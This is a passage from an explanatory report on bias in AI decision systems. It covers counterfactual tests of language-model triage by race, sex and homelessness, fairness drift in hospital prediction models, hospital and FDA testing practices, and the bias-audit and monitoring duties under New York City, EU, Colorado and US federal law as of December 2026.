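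The results for the other designs were less consistent. In the ring, the gap fell by 33% to 100%. In the hub, it shrank for four models, but for Mistral it reversed direction and grew. In the chain, a large gap remained for two models, and the gap widened for three. Each copy in a chain reads only one other answer, so the five versions are never fully combined.

These percentages also measure something different from the original gap. A mixed team makes one decision per patient and receives the same five versions whatever the patient's real race, so its final decision cannot depend on the race label. The researchers instead measured the difference, at the end of the discussion, between the copy that read the Black version and the copy that read the White version.

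Removing race from the description before the first step also eliminates the gap, and the study found that it did not reduce accuracy. This is much simpler than running five versions of every patient's description. Wang and colleagues argue that their method could still help when a record contains proxies for race, such as an address. But that would require convincing versions of the record for other races, and it is not obvious how to write them without changing medically relevant facts.

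The researchers also looked for differences by sex, using teams built from one model, and found none in the final decisions. During the discussion in the hub design, however, the gap between men and women in scan recommendations shifted in ten cases, each time in men's favour. Wang and colleagues see this as a hidden bias. The evidence is thin because they picked out those ten cases for having a shift. A difference that disappears before the final decision can also harm patients only if a doctor reads the discussion.

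### Whether more urgent care for a disadvantaged group is bias

Wang and colleagues argue that a model does harm by treating Black patients slightly more urgently than White patients, even though Black patients have often received worse care. Their reason is that care comes to depend on who the patient is rather than what the patient needs. An emergency department has a limited number of doctors and beds, so moving one patient up the queue moves others down. Patients can also suffer from too much care, through needless tests, hospital stays and bills.

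Triage is meant to ensure that the sickest patients are seen first. If two patients are equally sick, race does not justify treating one sooner, and a consistent gap is a bias whichever group it favours. But two patients with identical records are not always equally sick. Because pulse oximeters overstate blood oxygen more often in Black patients, a reading of 93% may be more concerning in a Black patient. Race can therefore provide some medical information when other measurements are biased.

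A correction for oximeters probably does not explain the models' behaviour. A sound correction would affect triage only when oxygen levels matter, and not for a broken wrist. None of the models' written reasons in the diverging cases mentioned race, so there is no sign of such a correction. Hispanic and Asian patients also got slightly more urgent triage than White patients in nearly all the teams. A more likely explanation is that training on human feedback makes models careful when a request mentions a minority group. In the pain study, the tendency to favour Black patients was weaker when only a name indicated race, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

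A model's bias could also be defended as a way to cancel out a doctor's, but this would work only if the two biases were about the same size and affected the same patients. For example, if staff tend to underestimate how sick Black patients are, advice that leans the other way might make the final decision more accurate. A hospital could not count on such a match, because the bias in the advice depends on which model is used and how a team shares the model's answers. Measuring the staff's bias and correcting it directly would be safer.

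The models generally rated patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so raising the urgency level for Black patients moved most models' ratings slightly closer to the hospital's. If the hospital's ratings were right, the main problem was that the models underestimated urgency in general, and a little more often for White patients. Raising the level for every patient rated too low would fix this without using race. But hospital staff may have been biased when they set those ratings, so matching them does not prove that a model is right.

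More care does not always benefit the patient. In the Mount Sinai study, the groups that got more urgent triage also got more recommendations for invasive treatment and mental health assessments. Whether a homeless patient benefits from an extra psychiatric assessment depends on whether the patient has a psychiatric problem, and a test with invented patients cannot establish that.

### Written cases and real patients

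Most of this evidence comes from cases written for the studies. A language model wrote the 500 cases in the early version of the Mount Sinai study. Young and Matthews used another model to draft their six, and experts invented the patients in Huang and colleagues' notes. Rickman used real records, as did Wang and colleagues, but they shortened, selected or rewrote them first. None of these studies followed patients to see whether anyone got worse care or became sicker because of a model's advice.

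Written cases make counterfactual tests easy, but they leave out much of what happens in a hospital. Real notes are longer and messier, and may indicate the patient's race only through an address, a family history or a way of speaking. A doctor may ignore a model's advice, or follow it more readily for some patients than for others, as judges did with risk scores. The models in the pain study had to answer in a fixed format with one sentence of explanation, which could have hidden bias that a full reply would show.

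Young and Matthews describe one 2026 study, by Jarrett and colleagues, that did link models' triage decisions to patients' outcomes. The models changed patients' priority in harmful ways when a record mentioned psychiatric illness, frequent visits, homelessness, age or drug use. Mentions of race, language or insurance had no such effect. These findings fit the results on stigmatising notes and homeless patients, and suggest that auditors who vary only race and sex miss the descriptions that affect current models most.

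A hospital could learn more by turning a model's advice on during some shifts and off during others, chosen at random, and comparing waiting times, missed diagnoses and return visits between the two groups of patients. The trial would also show what doctors did with the advice, which none of the tests on written cases could measure. Because serious mistakes in triage are uncommon, it would need many thousands of patients to detect a difference in harm.

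## How deployed systems are monitored and what the law requires

A bias test shows how a system treated the people in the test. After launch, the mix of people it assesses changes, staff change how they use it and the vendor updates it, so new bias can appear that no earlier test could have found. Detecting it takes repeated measurement, which few organisations do well. Laws on AI bias have only begun to require such measurement, and several had not taken effect by December 2026.

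### What monitoring requires

To track bias, an organisation must know which group each person belongs to and what eventually happened to them. It has to repeat the same measurement at regular intervals and decide in advance how large a gap between groups should trigger an alarm. Someone also needs the authority to change the system or switch it off.

Demographic data is often missing because nobody asked for it or because people declined to answer. For example, 60% of pymetrics applications had no recorded race. Outcome data is also missing for rejected job applicants and for welfare files that nobody investigated.

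Hospitals can check a model's predictions against what happens to their patients, but a useful model leads to care that changes those outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients in each of two groups, and 60 in each group would get pneumonia without extra care. Nurses prevent half of those cases in group A and none in group B. In the records, 30 flags will look correct in group A and 60 in group B. An auditor would conclude that the model raises more false alarms in group A, but the difference comes from group A's better care.

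An alarm set to catch smaller drops in a model's performance will also give more false alarms. Suppose a hospital sees 10 ill patients from a small group each quarter, and its model normally finds 80% of them. The standard error of the quarterly figure is about 13 percentage points. If the hospital checks five such groups every quarter for ten years, it will make 200 checks, and an alarm set two standard errors below 80% will go off about six or seven times even if nothing has changed. An alarm set three standard errors below will give only about one false alarm, but the measured rate will have to fall by about 38 points to set it off. Combining four quarters of data reduces the required drop to 19 points but delays the warning.

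Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the results. In Amsterdam, an official with the power to end the Smart Check pilot did so. British police chiefs also had a test result and the power to act on it, but they reversed their own fix after a month. For hospitals, researchers and policymakers still need to answer whether and when a change in fairness should lead to pausing a tool, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*.

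### Fairness that changes after launch

Researchers use the term fairness drift for a change over time in the gap between groups. A hospital that watches only a model's overall results can miss it, as in this example, where the model makes 1,000 predictions a year.

| | Correct in year 1 | Correct in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 680 of 800 (85%) | 700 of 800 (87.5%) |
| Group B | 170 of 200 (85%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
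| Everyone | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

Overall accuracy stays at 85% while a 12.5-percentage-point gap opens between the two groups. Because group A is four times as large as group B, a small improvement in its accuracy offsets a much larger decline in group B's.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for such changes in 1,739,666 operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on operations from 2013, following the design of a risk calculator that surgeons already use. The models did not use race as an input, and predicted whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or get pneumonia within 30 days. They then applied the models to operations from 2014 to 2023 and compared results by race and sex every quarter.

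The researchers ran two versions of each model, one of which never changed. For the other, a program checked whether predictions still matched actual outcomes among patients as a whole. When they didn't, it recalibrated the model by rescaling its predictions to fit recent data. The program recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

In the unchanged models, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened for all three outcomes. Recalibration had a different effect each time.

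| Model | Gap in accuracy between women and men after recalibration |
|---|---|
| Readmission | Returned to near its original size |
| Death | Widened, but by less |
| Pneumonia | Widened about as much as without recalibration |

Gaps between racial groups were more stable. The clearest change was in the pneumonia model, whose accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Recalibration improved the results for both groups, but the new gap remained.

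Which group the models appear to serve better depends on the measure, as it did in Florida's courts. In the 2013 test data, the models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, probably because complications were rarer among women. But the pneumonia model's true positive rate was 18 points lower for women. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have concluded that the models served women better.

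The unchanged pneumonia model also became fairer by one measure, but only because its calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Recalibration helped men more, so the gap was larger again in later years. Davis and colleagues think the benefit was uneven because men made up 91% of the patients, so an update fitted to everyone is mostly fitted to men.

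The study was exploratory. The researchers tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level than usual, and they built the models themselves instead of following ones in use. The study's main finding, that a fair model may not stay fair, does not depend on any single trend. Small numbers also make monitoring hard. Even in this national health system, an average of fewer than 90 women a quarter got pneumonia after surgery, so a single hospital would have almost none to count.

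### What hospitals check and device makers disclose

Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, as Healthcare Dive reported. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to test. Poorer hospitals tend to buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit local patients, Nong told the University of Minnesota. Her team's possible reasons for not testing include cost, a shortage of technical skill, no financial reward and a belief that testing is not required, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

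Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) covered a second year of similar survey data in a newer government report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They separated hospitals that checked most of their models from those that checked only some.

| Hospitals that use predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
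| Checked at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |
| Monitored at least a few models after launch | not asked | 79% |

The first row suggests that Nong's 44% refers to hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias. Hospitals checked more thoroughly in 2024, but hardly any new ones began checking. Another 21% did not know whether they checked, so only about 5% said they did not.

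These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check for bias. About half of the invited hospitals responded in 2024, usually through the chief information officer, and they could answer yes without saying which groups they compared or what they found. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Having several reviewers may help catch more problems, but each may also assume that another will act.

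A hospital that can't run its own tests has to rely on the manufacturer's, and public documents often contain little information about them. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the FDA's published summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Manufacturers may have sent the agency more than it published, but hospitals can't use unpublished information to choose a product. Reporting participants' race would not be enough either, because a device tested on Black patients can still miss more of their illnesses than it does for other patients. Buyers need the error rates for each group and the number of patients used to calculate them.

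### Incident records

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Most of the reports are news articles. Anyone can submit one, and editors group those about the same event. A hospital buying a triage model, for instance, could search the database for earlier failures and ask the vendor about them.

The number of incidents in a database depends on what people notice and report, so it doesn't measure the rate of harm. Suppose one system harms 1,000 people and 1% of those cases reach the database, while another harms 100 people and 20% do. The database will list 10 incidents for the first system and 20 for the second. It also doesn't count how often people used either system safely. A rising total might mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people use it or that more journalists cover it.

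Bias is especially likely to go unreported because a single decision often doesn't reveal it. A man wrongly arrested after a face search knows that something went wrong, but a rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection. The pymetrics gaps became visible only when researchers compared thousands of applications. Regulators who wait for complaints can miss such gaps.

### Legal duties in December 2026

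The table compares the main laws that apply to the systems in this report.

| Law | Who must measure what | How often | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers must have an independent auditor compare selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Every year | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | In force since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers must check their data for possible bias and monitor performance after sale | Throughout the system's life, with no set measure of bias | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
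| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Nobody has to compare groups; users must give notices, explanations and human review | At each covered decision | Up to $20,000 per violation | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| US health department's nondiscrimination rule | Hospitals and others must identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar inputs and reduce the risk of discrimination | Continuing, with no set interval | Possible loss of federal funds | These duties applied from May 2025 |
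| US employment discrimination law | No general duty to test; an employer must justify a harmful gap if someone challenges it | After a complaint or lawsuit | Court orders and back pay | In force, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing claims based on unequal effects |

### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. For tools that select people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For tools that give scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. The law does not require any particular result, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

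An impact ratio based on the share of each group scoring above the median can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them come from the first group and 5 from the second, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for published results and found 116 audits from the law's first 16 months. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule people. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An outsider therefore cannot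 tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, the problem that gives *Null Compliance* (2024) its title.

About 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Missing data made the rest hard to interpret, because 83% of audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s passed, and another x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

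s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

If an audit includes 100 known Black applicants, 50 of whom were selected, and 50 applicants of unknown race, the true Black selection rate could be anything from 33% to 67%. If the rate for White applicants is 50%, the audit would report an impact ratio of 1, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.67. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that gave enough information for this calculation. The figure fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

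Auditors may also use invented test data if an employer has too few real applicants. In one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random by computer, so the audit provided no information about the tool. Other audits pooled several employers' data, which can hide gaps at individual jobs. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so nobody could follow the results over time.

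The state comptroller, New York's public auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the right agency. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

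The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. But the small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most calls are misdirected. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Their employer, DCI, sells the bias audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement. In November 2026, WilmerHale described in *Don't Try This in New York City* an agency with a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and told companies to expect tougher enforcement in general.

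### The delayed European rules

The EU AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, policing, courts and welfare as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for possible biases, keep monitoring the systems after sale and report serious incidents. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them. The Act does not prescribe a measure such as the four-fifths rule, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

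Those duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law moved the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Difficulty in producing the technical standards helped cause the delay, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

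Systems in the first category that are on sale before the new date are exempt from the duties unless someone substantially modifies them later, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives a private employer a reason to keep an old hiring tool unchanged, which carries the same risk as the outdated face search software that British police used.

The amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. Under European privacy law, organisations generally need a special legal basis to process sensitive information such as ethnicity or health. The Act had provided one for finding and correcting bias, but only for developers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends this legal basis to other AI systems and models, but does not oblige anyone to use it.

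### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, never took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their high-risk systems every year. Businesses called it too burdensome, x.AI sued to block it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

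From January 1, 2027, organisations in Colorado must tell people when automated technology will materially influence a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, insurance or public benefits. If the decision is unfavourable, they have 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) states that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

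These rights help people correct mistakes in their records, such as a wrong address, but they do much less about bias. A person cannot correct a score, and one person's file cannot reveal a difference between groups. The law also largely exempts health providers and does not cover fraud prevention, so it might not apply to a model like Amsterdam's.

California's rules start on the same day but apply only when software replaces human decision-making. Businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. A hiring tool is exempt from this requirement if it works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. The exemption gives employers a good reason to test their tools, even without a direct order.

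### Federal rules and the retreat from disparate impact

The US health department's 2024 rule implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by health programs that receive federal money. It covers tools that support decisions about patients, from simple formulas to AI. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using these tools causes discrimination, but they do not have to calculate error rates.

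That duty covers the old kidney equation, which used race openly. A hospital following it would probably have missed the cost score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because the manufacturer had left race out. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but the hospital would have little reason to examine it.

Disparate impact is the legal idea best suited to these systems, because a claim needs no proof of intent. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the concept from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. The EEOC retreated further from disparate impact in December 2026, when it decided to rescind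 its employee selection guidelines.

The Civil Rights Act still allows workers to sue, as Derek Mobley is suing Workday. But an individual has to pay for the analysis and obtain records that a federal investigator could have demanded. Cities and states can enforce their own laws, so a worker's protection depends on where the job is.

### Cost, privacy and quotas

Business groups object first to the cost. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado published no estimate of what its rules would cost and would issue final versions shortly before they took effect. He asks for at least 12 months to comply. He also points out that the state's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. Consumer groups including EPIC want stronger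 rules.

The request for a cost estimate is reasonable, and small organisations may also have too little data for monitoring to be useful. A rural hospital with a few ill patients from each group could pay for monitoring every quarter and learn almost nothing. Vendors could instead collect results from all their customers and report them combined and, where numbers allow, by site. This would spread the cost, and the site results could reveal a problem that the combined figure hides.

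Privacy is a harder objection to collecting group data, because data that reveals discrimination can also be used to discriminate, as the Dutch tax authority did with nationality. People who remember such cases may not want to tell an employer or a welfare office their ethnicity. The EU permits the use of such data only when strictly necessary. Organisations must first consider less sensitive or synthetic data, replace names with codes, restrict access and delete the records promptly. Keeping the data with an auditor, away from the staff who decide cases, would further reduce the risk of misuse. Collecting no group data would prevent this misuse, but it would also leave biased systems undetected.

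Trump's order argues that an employer that can be sued whenever groups have unequal results may resort to quotas, adjusting its hiring until the numbers match and so treating individuals according to race. There is some evidence of this pressure. Pymetrics retrained its models until they passed the four-fifths rule. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, after the city threw out a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored high enough.

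However, a law can require employers to measure a gap without requiring them to remove it. New York's law requires no particular ratio, and disparate impact law lets an employer defend a test that produces a gap by showing that the test is relevant to the job. The pressure towards quotas comes mainly from judging a tool by selection rates alone. If employers also had to show how well their tests predict performance in each group, they would have a defence other than equal selection rates, and applicants would learn whether the tests were worth using.
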